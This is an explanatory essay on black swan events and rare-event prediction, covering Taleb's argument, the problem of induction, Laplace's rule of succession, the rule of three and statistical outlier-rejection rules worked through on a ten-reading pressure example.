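# Black Swans and Dismissed Outliers: Why Models Built on Past Data Miss Rare Events

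## What the argument claims

For most of European history, "black swan" was a figure of speech for something impossible, because every swan that Europeans had seen was white. Today the phrase means a rare, surprising event with very large effects. It also refers to the argument that the events that matter most tend to be missing from the past data that people and their models use to make predictions. The essayist and statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the phrase its present meaning in his book *The Black Swan* (2007).

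### From the bird to the event

The Roman satirist Juvenal likened a good wife to a black swan, meaning that nobody would ever find one. The Conversation's *A rare bird*, an essay on the image's history, traces versions of his phrase through several European languages, and the newspaper SCMP gives "honest lawyer" as a later use of the joke. In 1636 the Dutch mariner Antonie Caen noted black birds "as large as swans" off Bernier Island in Western Australia, probably the first European sighting on record. The better-known sighting came in 1697, when Willem de Vlamingh's expedition met many black swans on the river that now runs through Perth. De Vlamingh recorded no amazement, noting only that the birds were "quite black". His expedition caught three, which died before reaching Europe.

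The news then spread slowly. The ornithologist John Latham gave the species a scientific name in 1790. Two years later the botanist Jacques Labillardière noted black swans in Tasmania, apparently unaware that other Europeans already knew of them, and live birds reached Europe only in 1804. One black bird is logically enough to disprove the belief that all swans are white, but the familiar story that it overturned the belief at once is rather misleading, because a century passed before the decisive observation became widely known. Only Europeans ever held the belief; the Noongar people of Western Australia had a traditional story explaining why swans are black.

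Philosophers took up the bird as an illustration. Low (2016), in *Black swan*, lists John Stuart Mill, Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper among those who used it to show that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white. Taleb starts from the same point in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book, and then moves from the bird to the event. A "Black Swan", which he capitalises, has three attributes:

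1. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility.
2. Its effect is extreme.
3. After it has happened, people construct explanations that make it look predictable.

Taleb's examples of black swans include the outbreak of war in 1914, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet. A black swan can therefore be good news. By symmetry, he also counts cases where something everyone expected fails to happen.

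The third attribute is that people agree afterwards that the signs were there, which explains why the surprises keep coming. People tend to conclude that they should watch for those particular signs next time. Taleb's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along the route of the previous German invasion and that Hitler's army went around. In his view, the French had learned too specific a lesson from history.

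### A logical problem and a problem of size

The swan example makes it easy to confuse two claims. The first is a point of logic, that a single exception refutes a general law even if the exception matters to no one. The black swan itself mattered to hardly anyone outside ornithology. Taleb argues instead that a small number of rare events have most of the effect on history, markets and individual lives, and he warns readers in a footnote against confusing this with the philosophers' problem. An event can have enormous effects without refuting any law. A market crash, for example, contradicts no general statement about markets unless someone has claimed that prices never fall that far.

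The logical claim needs no data, but the claim about size needs measurements, in each domain, of how much of a total comes from its largest members. *On the Plumage of Birds* offers few such measurements. Taleb asks readers to count the important events of their own lives and consider how many came on schedule, and he lists wars and crashes. Both exercises select events for being large and surprising, so they could hardly fail to support the claim. Taleb recognizes this problem, since he calls piling up examples that fit a story "naïve empiricism" and says his case rests instead on the structure of randomness. The claim about size has to be tested by examining that structure, which mathematicians study under the name of fat tails.

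### Relative to whom

Whether an event counts as a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the men who planned them. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, a technical monograph, Taleb (2020) gives the example of a turkey's slaughter, which is a black swan to the turkey but a white swan to the butcher. He regards the search for an "objective" black swan, the same for all observers, as the worst misreading of his idea.

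This makes the idea more precise but also harder to test. Almost any large event surprises somebody, so calling an event "a black swan" conveys very little. A testable version has to specify the observer, the date and the information the observer had by then.

Expecting an event can also change it. Taleb argues that if the risk of the September 11 attacks had been reasonably conceivable the day before, airlines would have had locked bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would have failed. Surprise can help cause an attack by an adversary, but it only adds to the damage from a natural disaster such as the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which Taleb discusses alongside the attacks. A warning system would have saved many lives in 2004 but would not have stopped the wave.

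### A little statistics

People with a record of past measurements can calculate how surprising a new one is. The *distribution* of a quantity describes which values it takes and how often. Its *mean* is the average, and its *standard deviation* measures how widely the values scatter around the mean. Taleb gives an example of five daily changes, such as changes in temperature, of −23, 7, −3, 20 and −1. Their mean is zero, and their average size, ignoring the minus signs, is 10.8. The standard deviation is higher, at 15.7. It is calculated by squaring each change, adding the squares to get 988, dividing by four (one less than the number of observations, as is usual for a sample) and taking the square root. Squaring gives large values extra weight, so the −23 alone supplies 529 of the 988.

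The *normal curve*, or bell curve, is the distribution behind much of standard statistics. Values cluster around the mean and thin out very fast on either side. About 68 per cent lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135, which is roughly once in two years for a quantity measured daily. For six standard deviations, the chance is about one in a billion, or roughly once in 2.8 million years.

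The far ends of a distribution are its *tails*. The normal curve has thin tails, which suits human height. Wealth has fat tails, so one very rich person can own most of the wealth in a sample. If a value six standard deviations out appears in a few years of daily data, it is almost certainly not a one-in-a-billion accident. It may be a faulty reading or a sign that the normal curve was the wrong curve to use.

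Here, a *model* is any rule that turns information into a prediction. *Fitting* a model means adjusting its numbers until its output matches past observations as closely as possible. A normal curve has two numbers to adjust, the mean and the standard deviation, while a neural network has a great many. People usually call fitting a neural network "training" and the observations *training data*. A data-driven model relies only on patterns in its data, while a physics-based model also uses physical equations to compute how a system behaves.

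### Grey swans

Grey swans are extreme events that are known to be possible but are so rare that past data contain few or no examples, though writers define the term differently. Taleb uses it for consequential, very infrequent events that remain consistent with a statistical model. Under his definition, the same market crash can be a grey swan to an analyst who fits a fat-tailed distribution and a black swan to one who fits a normal curve.

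*Grey swan tropical cyclones* (Lin and Emanuel, 2015) defines grey swans as destructive storms that people would not predict from history alone but might foresee by combining historical data with physical knowledge. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, does not qualify because several studies had anticipated its impact on the city. Hurricane Sandy does not qualify either, because its surge at the southern tip of Manhattan in 2012 was 2.8 metres, well below the 4.0 metres of a New York hurricane in 1821. A tropical cyclone in the Persian Gulf does qualify, because nobody has ever recorded one there but Lin and Emanuel's simulations produced them. They estimated the yearly chance of a storm surge of about 4 metres or more at Dubai at roughly one in 10,000.

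We can know that an event is possible without knowing how likely it is. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) define gray swans as plausible outcomes that have not yet occurred, and black swans as extreme events unknown before they happen. They simulated Hurricane Fiona, which ran north to Canada in 2022, and made small changes to the starting conditions in a weather model until the storm turned west into the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had. The simulated storm's central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with Sandy's 940, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. The model was too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane, which they call a major weakness. The method also doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is. None of 1,000 simulations with random changes to the starting conditions came near it.

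### Two ways to miss an event

A forecast can miss an event for two reasons, and they call for different remedies. Sometimes someone dismissed a telling observation as an instrument fault, a fluke or a distraction, and treating that evidence more carefully would have helped. In other cases, the data contained nothing like the event, so even the most careful rereading would not have helped.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created the second failure in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of FourCastNet, a data-driven weather model, on global weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained another after removing every sample with a strong tropical cyclone, roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale, and tested this reduced-data version on Category 5 storms. Those storms were *out-of-distribution*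 for it, meaning unlike anything its *training distribution* (the range and frequency of cases behind its training data) would produce. Meteorologists have observed plenty of Category 5 storms, but Sun and colleagues call these gray swans relative to the model's training set, much as Taleb defines black swans relative to an observer.

The experiment also shows how the first failure can cause the second. If one analyst deletes the extreme readings and passes on the cleaned file, anyone who fits a model to that file has no record that the extremes occurred.

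Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, sorts black swans into three types by what people knew beforehand, and these types fit the two failures fairly well. "Unknown unknowns" are events that nobody had thought of, and they belong with the second failure. "Unknown knowns" are events that others knew about but the surprised party did not. They are closer to the first failure because the observation existed, as it did when Labillardière reached Tasmania. The third type, events that people judged too improbable to take seriously, can arise from either failure, since people may have dismissed a warning or fitted a thin-tailed curve to data from a period without extreme events.

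Taleb's definition covers the second failure better than the first. If a discarded reading did point to the event, the past contained a sign that it was possible, so the event was not strictly a black swan for the person who held that reading. The word "outlier" obscures this because Taleb uses it for the surprising event, while statisticians use it for an observation far from the value expected from the other observations or the model fitted to them. A statistical outlier is already in the record, and someone has to decide what to do with it.

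### The premises

Taleb does not set his argument out in steps. With dismissed observations included, it needs six premises:

1. A record without exceptions does not show that exceptions are impossible. This is logic, and it leaves open how improbable a long record can make them.
2. In many domains a few extreme events account for most of the total effect. This is a claim about quantities, which can hold for wealth and fail for height.
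3. People often set aside observations that do not fit, and some of these prove to be the most important in the record. A fair test has to count the rejections that were right along with the famous mistakes.
4. Extreme events are so rare that a record of ordinary length holds few or none, and statistical methods cannot reliably supply the missing ones by extending the curve.
5. A model fitted to such a record goes wrong on events beyond it and gives no sign of doing so. Researchers can check this directly by removing the extremes, retraining the model and comparing the forecasts.
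6. No other source of knowledge, such as physical theory or the warnings of people who saw the event coming, fills the gap.

The practical conclusion is that people should stop trying to forecast the largest events and should instead arrange their affairs so that they lose little when a forecast is wrong and gain a lot from a lucky surprise.

The conclusion depends heavily on the sixth premise, which is the easiest to overlook. A critic can accept the other five and still reject it. Lin and Emanuel in effect do this for the Persian Gulf, where no cyclones are on record, by deriving the storm from physics. Their advice also differs. They write that people can only react quickly to a true black swan and recover from it, but can better foresee a grey one and prepare for it systematically.

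## What a record without exceptions can show

The first premise, that a record without exceptions does not rule exceptions out, is much older than Taleb. David Hume made the classic case for it in 1748, and mathematicians have since worked out how much evidence a long record without exceptions gives against future ones. Their answers are useful, but they depend on an assumption that fails in Taleb's favourite example.

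### The problem of induction

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume asks what justifies concluding from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow. Logic alone can't justify it, because the sun could stay down without contradiction. Experience can't either, because every argument from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, and using experience to prove that assumption is circular. Bread has always nourished people, but Hume found no argument that justified concluding that the next loaf will.

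Hume thought only a fool or a madman would stop relying on experience, but he was puzzled that repetition should matter. If reason alone led people from past to future, one case should be as good as a hundred identical ones, yet people trust only a long uniform run.

Bertrand Russell argued in *On Induction*, a chapter of his 1912 introduction to philosophy, that we can't settle the doubt by pointing out that the future has always turned out like the past. That experience covers only "past futures", and the doubt concerns future ones. He concluded that people must either accept a principle of induction as self-evident or give up justifying their expectations. *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* lists several replies, including that reasoning from experience is part of what "reasonable" means.

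In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper rejects induction altogether. He argues that calling a conclusion only probable doesn't help, because that claim also needs a principle to support it, and that principle needs another. He relies instead on the asymmetry in the swan example, where observations can refute a general law but never prove it. Scientists can therefore test a law by trying to refute it. Popper calls a law that survives "corroborated", but he doesn't think survival makes it true or even probable.

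Popper conceded that people can always dodge a refutation by adding a special assumption or by changing a definition, such as insisting that the black bird is not a swan. His remedy was to define scientific method so that it forbids such moves, but this is a rule about how scientists should behave, and logic alone does not enforce it. His approach also leaves a practical gap. A bank deciding whether to make a loan wants to know how likely the borrower is to default, and it can't get that probability from the fact that a claim has not been refuted so far.

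### The chicken and the turkey

In Bertrand Russell's example, a man feeds a chicken every day of its life until he wrings its neck. Repetition makes animals and people expect more of the same, and Russell used the story to separate that fact from the question of whether the expectation is justified. He still saw value in past records, and he defended the people who believed that all swans were white. Someone who had seen a great many white swans could soundly conclude that all swans were probably white. The discovery of black swans would not show that the reasoning was bad, because improbable things do happen. But a person who also knew how much colour varies within animal species would have had reason to be more careful.

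*One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, a chapter of *The Black Swan*, credits Russell with the example but replaces the chicken with a turkey. The turkey is fed regularly for 1,000 days and dies just before Thanksgiving. Taleb says its confidence grows with each meal and is highest when the danger is greatest. He suggests that its experience may have been worse than none.

Taleb is not quite consistent about how much the turkey could have learned. In the caption to his graph of the turkey's life, he claims that a thousand days of history reveal "nothing" about what comes next. In the text, he allows that the turkey can learn "a lot, perhaps", though a little less than it thinks. The second claim is much easier to defend, and probability theory offers ways to calculate how far the turkey overestimates what it can learn.

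### Laplace's rule of succession

The best-known calculation is by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of an 1814 work, introduces the method with an urn holding two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. This result was certain if both balls are white and had a probability of 1/4 if only one is. Laplace treats the two hypotheses as equally likely at the start, so they now have probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. The chance that a third draw will be white is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

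In Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis starts with a probability, its *prior*. The reasoner multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

For a run of good days, let p be the unknown chance that any given day is good. Laplace assumes that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A given value of p makes n good days in a row with probability pⁿ, so after such a run each value of p has a weight proportional to pⁿ. The chance that the next day is good is the average of p under those weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

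∫ pⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫ pⁿ dp = 1/(n+2) ÷ 1/(n+1) = (n+1)/(n+2)

After 1,000 good days in a row, the rule of succession puts the chance that the next day is bad at 1 in 1,002. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. The naturalist Buffon had earlier put the chance of failure after n sunrises at 1 in 2ⁿ. After ten days that is 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 in 12 under Laplace's rule, so even a short record can support very different estimates under different assumptions.

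The rule partly explains why repetition matters, since each good day makes higher values of p more probable. But the reasoning is still circular in the way Hume described, because it assumes that p will be the same tomorrow as it was yesterday.

The same averaging gives (n+1)/(n+m+1) as the probability that, after n good days, the next m will *all* be good. If n and m are both 1,000, this is 1,001/2,001, so the chance of at least one bad day is almost exactly half. A clean record therefore has about even odds of lasting as long again. After 5,000 years of sunrises, that would mean an even chance of a missed one in the next 5,000. Laplace did not believe this, and he immediately added that the odds of a sunrise are "incomparably greater" for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

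### Why a general law gains nothing

As m grows, (n+1)/(n+m+1) shrinks towards zero, so a law that covers infinitely many days has probability zero, however long the record behind it. This happens because "every day is good" requires p to be exactly 1, and a uniform prior over the values between 0 and 1 gives zero probability to any single value. Updating on the evidence multiplies that prior probability, so the result is still zero.

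Popper notes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found that universal laws have zero probability in his own theory of induction, and concluded that science could manage without them. By contrast, Russell's *On Induction* holds that enough favourable cases bring a general law as close to certainty as one likes.

Either result is possible, depending on the prior. In Laplace's urn, the hypothesis that both balls are white starts at 1/2, so ten white draws raise its probability to 1,024/1,025. The statistician Harold Jeffreys argued that scientists should likewise give laws without exceptions some probability at the start. Suppose someone gives 1 per cent to the law that every day is good and spreads the remaining 99 per cent evenly over p. The law makes 1,000 good days certain, while the spread gives them a probability of 1/1,001, so the record raises the law's probability to about 91 per cent.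 If the law starts at one in a million, the same record raises it only to about one in 1,000. The record multiplies the odds by 1,001 in both cases, but it can't supply the starting odds.

### The rule of three

Many statisticians prefer not to choose a prior and instead calculate how common bad days could be without making a clean record surprising. If each day independently has a chance q of being bad, the probability of n days without a bad one is (1−q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1−q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n.

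Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of an event that hasn't occurred in n observations. If the true rate were any higher, a record without exceptions would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. For 1,000 days without an exception, the limit is about 1 in 333. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) recommended the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. If none of the 30 patients in a small medical trial has a bad reaction, the true rate could still be close to one in ten.

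The rule also shows how long a record must be to rule out a given rate. For a rate of one in 1,000 days, it takes about 3,000 days without an event. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) uses the same ratio, suggesting that it takes perhaps 3,000 days of data to establish the frequency of an event that happens every 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for one that happens every 5,000. This is optimistic, because 3,000 days would contain three once-in-1,000-days events on average but could easily contain one or five. Estimating the rate to within roughly 10 per cent takes about 100 events, which would require more than 270 years of data.

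Lin and Emanuel give the storm surge at Dubai a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 years of records without such a surge. The absence of Persian Gulf cyclones from existing records is therefore very weak evidence against their estimate.

### Kinds not yet seen

The rule of three applies to an event that has already been defined, such as a bad reaction. I. J. Good's *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) gives a method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has yet seen. Good credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

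Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 200 birds from 25 species, and eight of those species appear only once. The estimated chance that the next bird is a new species is 8/200, or 4 per cent. This estimate comes from taking each bird off the list in turn and checking whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. Eight birds would have been new, because each is the only one of its species on the list.

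The Good–Turing method needs no prior and no list of possible species, which makes it attractive for thinking about the unknown. But it does worst on a record without exceptions. If someone has seen a million swans, all white, no kind appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next swan will be a new kind is zero. That doesn't prove there are no other kinds, and the rule of three would still allow up to three exceptions per million. The method is more useful when a record contains many oddities. A hospital that keeps seeing diagnoses it has never made before should expect another, even if nobody there can guess what it will be.

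### When the future comes from a different process

Laplace's rule, the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate all assume that future cases come from the same process as past ones. Laplace himself wrote that if someone changes the coin before every throw, past throws can't help us predict future ones. We can likewise use a million white swans seen in Europe to set a limit on how many European swans are black, but not to predict the color of swans on a river in Western Australia.

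Laplace's 1 in 1,002 assumes that the turkey faces the same chance of death every morning, but the farmer is feeding it in order to kill it by a fixed date. Anyone who understands farms would take the regular meals as a sign that slaughter is coming, which more data of the same kind would not have shown the turkey. Laplace's caveat about the sun therefore applies in both directions. Someone who knows the mechanism can be much more confident of tomorrow's sunrise than the rule implies, and should be much less confident that the turkey will survive its last Wednesday.

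The way people collect a record can violate the assumption too. Taleb points out that surviving businesses tend to have reassuring histories because the disasters happened to the others. Suppose 1,000 banks each have a one-in-ten chance of failing within a decade, and an analyst studies only the 900 or so still open at the end. She has about 9,000 bank-years without a failure, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of one failure in 3,000 bank-years, but the true rate is about one in 95.

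Even where the assumption holds, these methods deal only with how often something happens. Suppose a trader has made $1 a day for 1,000 days. By the rule of three, a bad day could happen as often as 0.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, the business makes money on average if a bad day costs $100, but loses about $2 a day if it costs $1,000. A record with no bad days can't show how much one would cost. In the summer of 1982, by Taleb's account, large American banks lost close to everything they had ever earned when borrowers in South and Central America defaulted. Explaining how a single value can outweigh all the others takes different mathematics.

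### Possibilities that nobody listed

Laplace knew that the sun might fail to rise. The problem is harder when nobody has thought of the possibility. Bayesian reasoning updates a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever happens. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to keep a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change their minds. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

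People can follow this advice only for possibilities they have thought of. They can add a catch-all entry, "something else", and give it a probability of 5 per cent, but they will then have trouble updating that figure. To update it, they need to know how probable the evidence would be if "something else" were true, and nobody can work that out for a hypothesis with no content.

In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Zabell (1992) avoids part of this difficulty by assigning probabilities to patterns of sameness and difference. Before seeing any swans, a person with no concept of a black one can still consider how likely it is that the first three will be alike and the fourth will differ. Zabell assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. Under some further simplifying assumptions, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is θ/(n+θ), where n is the number of observations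 so far and θ reflects how readily new kinds appear. If θ is 1, then after 1,000 white swans the chance that the next is of a new kind is 1 in 1,001, and the chance of at least one new kind among the next 1,000 is one half. Both figures are very close to Laplace's, but this method doesn't require listing "black" in advance. Zabell traced the idea to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who modified Laplace's rule in 1838 to allow for kinds not yet seen.

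This shows that a person can coherently assign a probability to seeing a kind of event they have never seen before. But someone still has to choose θ, and a value near zero best fits a record containing only one kind, much as Good–Turing gives zero for the swans. The theory also assumes that the order of events carries no information, which is false for the turkey.

*"Reverse Bayesianism"* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) covers how probabilities should change after someone discovers a new possibility. Suppose an insurer believes its next large claim will come from a fire with probability 60 per cent and a flood with probability 40 per cent. It then realises that a cyberattack could also cause one, and gives that 10 per cent. Under reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of fire and flood shrink in proportion, to 54 and 36 per cent, so fire remains one and a half times as likely as flood. The name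 comes from running ordinary Bayesian updating backwards. If the insurer later ruled out cyberattacks, ordinary updating would return the probabilities to 60 and 40 per cent. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people's choices should be consistent with one another as their awareness grows.

The rule doesn't determine the 10 per cent, which is usually the most important number. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) also deny that the old proportions should always survive, because a new possibility can bear on the old ones. For example, an insurer might think a fire equally likely at two warehouses until it learns that lithium batteries can ignite by themselves. If only one warehouse stores batteries, a fire there should now seem more likely. A defender of the rule could reply that the proportions still hold for fires from the causes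 already known, but then the right answer depends on how finely the insurer happened to describe the possibilities before it learned about batteries.

*Awareness of Unawareness* (2017) extends Karni and Vierø's earlier theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet describe. Such a person's choices can reveal how probable she thinks a discovery like this is and whether she welcomes or fears it, but the theory doesn't determine either judgement.

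## How outliers are rejected, and when rejection is right

A record can also lack exceptions because somebody removed them, and scientists have argued since the early nineteenth century about when that is legitimate. As Anscombe (1960) recounts in *Rejection of Outliers*, the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely for lying far from the rest, because any other policy would make his results arbitrary. In 1852 the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce published the first rejection rule based on probability, and many others followed. Even writers who disapproved of all rejection usually allowed it for "obviously incorrect readings", so the dispute was mostly about which observations could be rejected.

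### The main rules

Every rule compares a reading's distance from the centre of the data with a limit. In the simplest version, the analyst divides the reading's distance from the mean by the standard deviation to get its *standard score*, and rejects the reading if the score is above 3 or below −3.

In 1863, William Chauvenet proposed a limit that depends on the number of readings, n. Under *Chauvenet's criterion*, the analyst rejects a reading if a deviation at least that large has a probability below 1/(2n) under the normal curve. For ten readings, the threshold is 5 per cent, or 1.96 standard deviations. The limit rises slowly with n, and Nkurunziza and Vermeire (2014) calculate that it is stricter than the three-standard-deviation rule for samples of up to 185. *Peirce's criterion for the elimination of suspect experimental data* (Ross, 2003) lists Boeing and the US Environmental Protection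 Agency among the users of Chauvenet's criterion.

*Peirce's criterion* compares the probability of the errors with every reading kept to the probability of the errors that remain after dropping the doubtful readings, multiplied by the probability of making exactly that many abnormal observations. If the first is smaller, the analyst rejects the doubtful readings. In practice, people look up the limit in a table. For ten readings, it is 1.878 standard deviations from the mean if one reading is doubtful, 1.570 if two are and 1.380 if three are. The analyst starts by assuming one doubtful reading, then two, and so on, always using the original mean and standard deviation, until a step rejects nothing new.

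*Grubbs' test* looks only at the most extreme reading and allows for the fact that the largest of many readings is bound to lie further out. A value three or more standard deviations above the mean is very rare for a single normal reading, but the largest of 40 readings has a 5.3 per cent chance of lying that far out and the largest of 100 has a 12.6 per cent chance, as Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) show in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the limit as

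(n−1)/√n × √(t² / (n−2+t²))

where t comes from a standard table (Student's t distribution) and depends on n and on the risk of a false alarm that the analyst accepts. With ten readings and a 5 per cent risk, the limit is 2.29 standard deviations.

The statistician John Tukey identified outliers using quartiles instead of the mean and standard deviation. To draw *Tukey's fences*, the analyst sorts the readings and finds the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half of them. One fence lies below the lower quartile and the other above the upper quartile, each at one and a half times the distance between the quartiles. Any reading outside the fences is suspect.

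Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a *modified Z-score*, which measures a reading's distance from the median. It replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of all the readings' distances from the median. The score is 0.6745 × distance ÷ MAD. The constant makes the score comparable to an ordinary Z-score when the data are normally distributed. They suggest flagging readings that score above 3.5.

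### Ten pressures, six rules

Ross gives ten pressure readings from one experiment, in kilopascals: 89.0, 90.0, 98.1, 99.0, 100.2, 101.2, 101.5, 102.0, 102.0 and 103.0. The two lowest look suspicious. The mean is 98.6 and the standard deviation is 5.02, so the standard scores of 89.0 and 90.0 are 1.91 and 1.71. The quartiles are 98.1 and 102.0, the median is 100.7 and the MAD is 1.5. Ross calculated the results for Peirce's and Chauvenet's criteria, and the other rows follow from the definitions above.

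| Rule | Lowest pressure it accepts (kPa) | Readings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 83.5 | None |
| Grubbs' test, 5 per cent risk | 87.1 | None |
| Chauvenet's criterion | 88.8 | None |
| Peirce's criterion | 89.2, then 90.7 | 89.0 and 90.0 |
| Tukey's fences | 92.3 | 89.0 and 90.0 |
| Modified Z-score above 3.5 | 92.9 | 89.0 and 90.0 |

Rejecting both readings raises the mean only from 98.6 to 100.9 but cuts the standard deviation from 5.02 to 1.66. The choice of rejection rule can therefore make the reported measurement look three times as precise.

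Ross recommends Peirce's criterion as the more rigorous of the two older rules. But Anscombe estimates that both reject at least one reading from roughly half of all samples that contain no errors, and he complains that nobody had explained why any particular rejection rate was the right one. Iglewicz and Hoaglin cite simulations in which Tukey's fences flagged at least one good reading in 20 per cent of normal samples of ten and 52 per cent of normal samples of 100. They therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate a reading, not to delete it. Doubling the distance to the fences reduces those figures to 2.6 and 0.3 per cent, but it would also leave both suspicious pressures unflagged.

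### A limit that no reading can reach

The three-standard-deviation rule has an arbitrary limit, but its worse defect is that it can never reject a reading in a sample of ten or fewer. An extreme reading increases the standard deviation used to judge it.

Suppose one reading differs from the mean by d. Deviations from the mean always add up to zero, so the other n−1 deviations must add up to −d. Their squares have the smallest possible total when they are all equal, at −d/(n−1) each, and that total is d²/(n−1). All n squares together therefore come to at least

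d² + d²/(n−1) = d² × n/(n−1)

If one of n readings lies a distance d from their mean, the squared standard deviation, calculated with the n−1 divisor, is at least d² × n/(n−1)². The reading's standard score, d divided by the standard deviation, therefore can't exceed (n−1)/√n. This limit is 2.85 for ten readings and 3.02 for eleven. A reading can't be six standard deviations from the mean in a sample of fewer than 38.

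Suppose somebody copies the 89.0 as 8.9. The mean drops to 90.6 and the standard deviation rises to 28.9, so the wrong value has a standard score of only 2.82 and is not rejected. In NIST's example for Grubbs' test, seven measurements of a uranium isotope lie between 199 and 203 and the eighth is 245.57. The eighth also has a low score, 2.47, which is almost the maximum possible for eight readings. Grubbs' test still rejects it, because its limit depends on the sample size.

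### Masking

The miscopied 8.9 also hides the 90.0, which now lies almost exactly on the mean. Statisticians call this *masking*: outliers distort the mean and standard deviation so much that the analyst fails to detect some or all of them. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate it with ten values, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two at 8.2 and 8.3. The two high values are obvious outliers, but their standard scores are only 1.87 and 1.91. Their modified Z-scores are about 26, because two extreme values out of ten hardly change the median or the MAD.

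*The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and A Criterion for the Rejection* (Pearson and Chandra Sekar, 1936) shows how severe the problem is for a close relative of Grubbs' test. With its limit set to reject one good reading in every ten clean samples, the test can't reject more than one outlier in a sample of ten, however extreme the outliers are. It can't reject more than two until the sample reaches 22, or more than three until it reaches 32. Two outliers close together on the same side can prevent any rejection. Repeating the test after removing each outlier doesn't help if the first test finds none.

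The ten pressures show this too. Leaving the 89.0 out of the mean and standard deviation before scoring it removes the (n−1)/√n limit, but its score rises only to 2.71 because the 90.0 is still in the calculation. A variant that NIST describes, the *generalized ESD test*, avoids this problem by scoring all the removed readings before rejecting any. The analyst chooses the largest plausible number of outliers, removes that many readings one at a time, and scores each against the readings left at that point. She then finds the last score that exceeds its limit and rejects the reading with that score and every reading removed before it. The 89.0 scores 1.91, below its limit of 2.29. After it is removed, the 90.0 scores 2.45, above its limit of 2.2, so the test rejects both.

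This test has the opposite hazard, *swamping*, in which an analyst who looks for too many outliers labels good readings as outliers along with a bad one. NIST's *GRUBBS TEST*, from the manual for the agency's statistical software, recommends plotting the data as well, since a graph often reveals either problem.

### Reducing an outlier's weight

A rule that only keeps or deletes readings makes the result jump when a reading crosses the limit. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a family of estimators that avoid this. Readings within a chosen distance c of the centre get full weight, and a reading farther out gets a weight of c divided by its distance from the centre. A reading at ten times c, for example, gets a tenth of full weight. Because the centre and the weights depend on each other, a computer recalculates each in turn until they stop changing.

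For the ten pressures, a common choice is to divide the MAD by 0.6745 and set c to one and a half times the result, which gives 3.34 kilopascals. Huber's estimate is then 100.0, between the mean of all ten readings and the mean of the eight that Peirce's criterion keeps. The 89.0 gets about 30 per cent of a normal reading's weight and the 90.0 about 33 per cent. If somebody copies 89.0 as 8.9, the mean falls by 8 kilopascals but Huber's estimate doesn't change, because the weight shrinks exactly as fast as the distance grows. Statisticians call estimators with this kind of protection *robust*.

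A robust estimate can measure the wrong quantity, however. Anscombe points out that someone studying the output of a farm or factory needs the mean yield and can't substitute the median, because most of the variation is real. Similarly, an insurer that gives less weight to the largest claims gets a stable figure for the typical claim, but still has to pay the large ones in full.

### The case for rejection

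In routine laboratory work, most outliers are probably errors, and a single error can badly distort an average. People miscopy digits, set instruments wrongly and measure the wrong sample far more often than they discover a new effect.

Anscombe compares a rejection rule to fire insurance. The premium is the precision lost when the rule discards good readings, and the protection is a smaller error when a bad reading occurs. The loss is small if the analyst knows the usual spread of the measurements and has a large sample. Rejecting readings more than 3.14 standard deviations from the mean then increases the variance of the estimated mean (the square of its standard deviation) by about 2 per cent, and a limit of 3.37 increases it by about 1 per cent. A chemist who runs the same assay every day can sensibly accept that loss without deciding whether each rejected reading was really an error.

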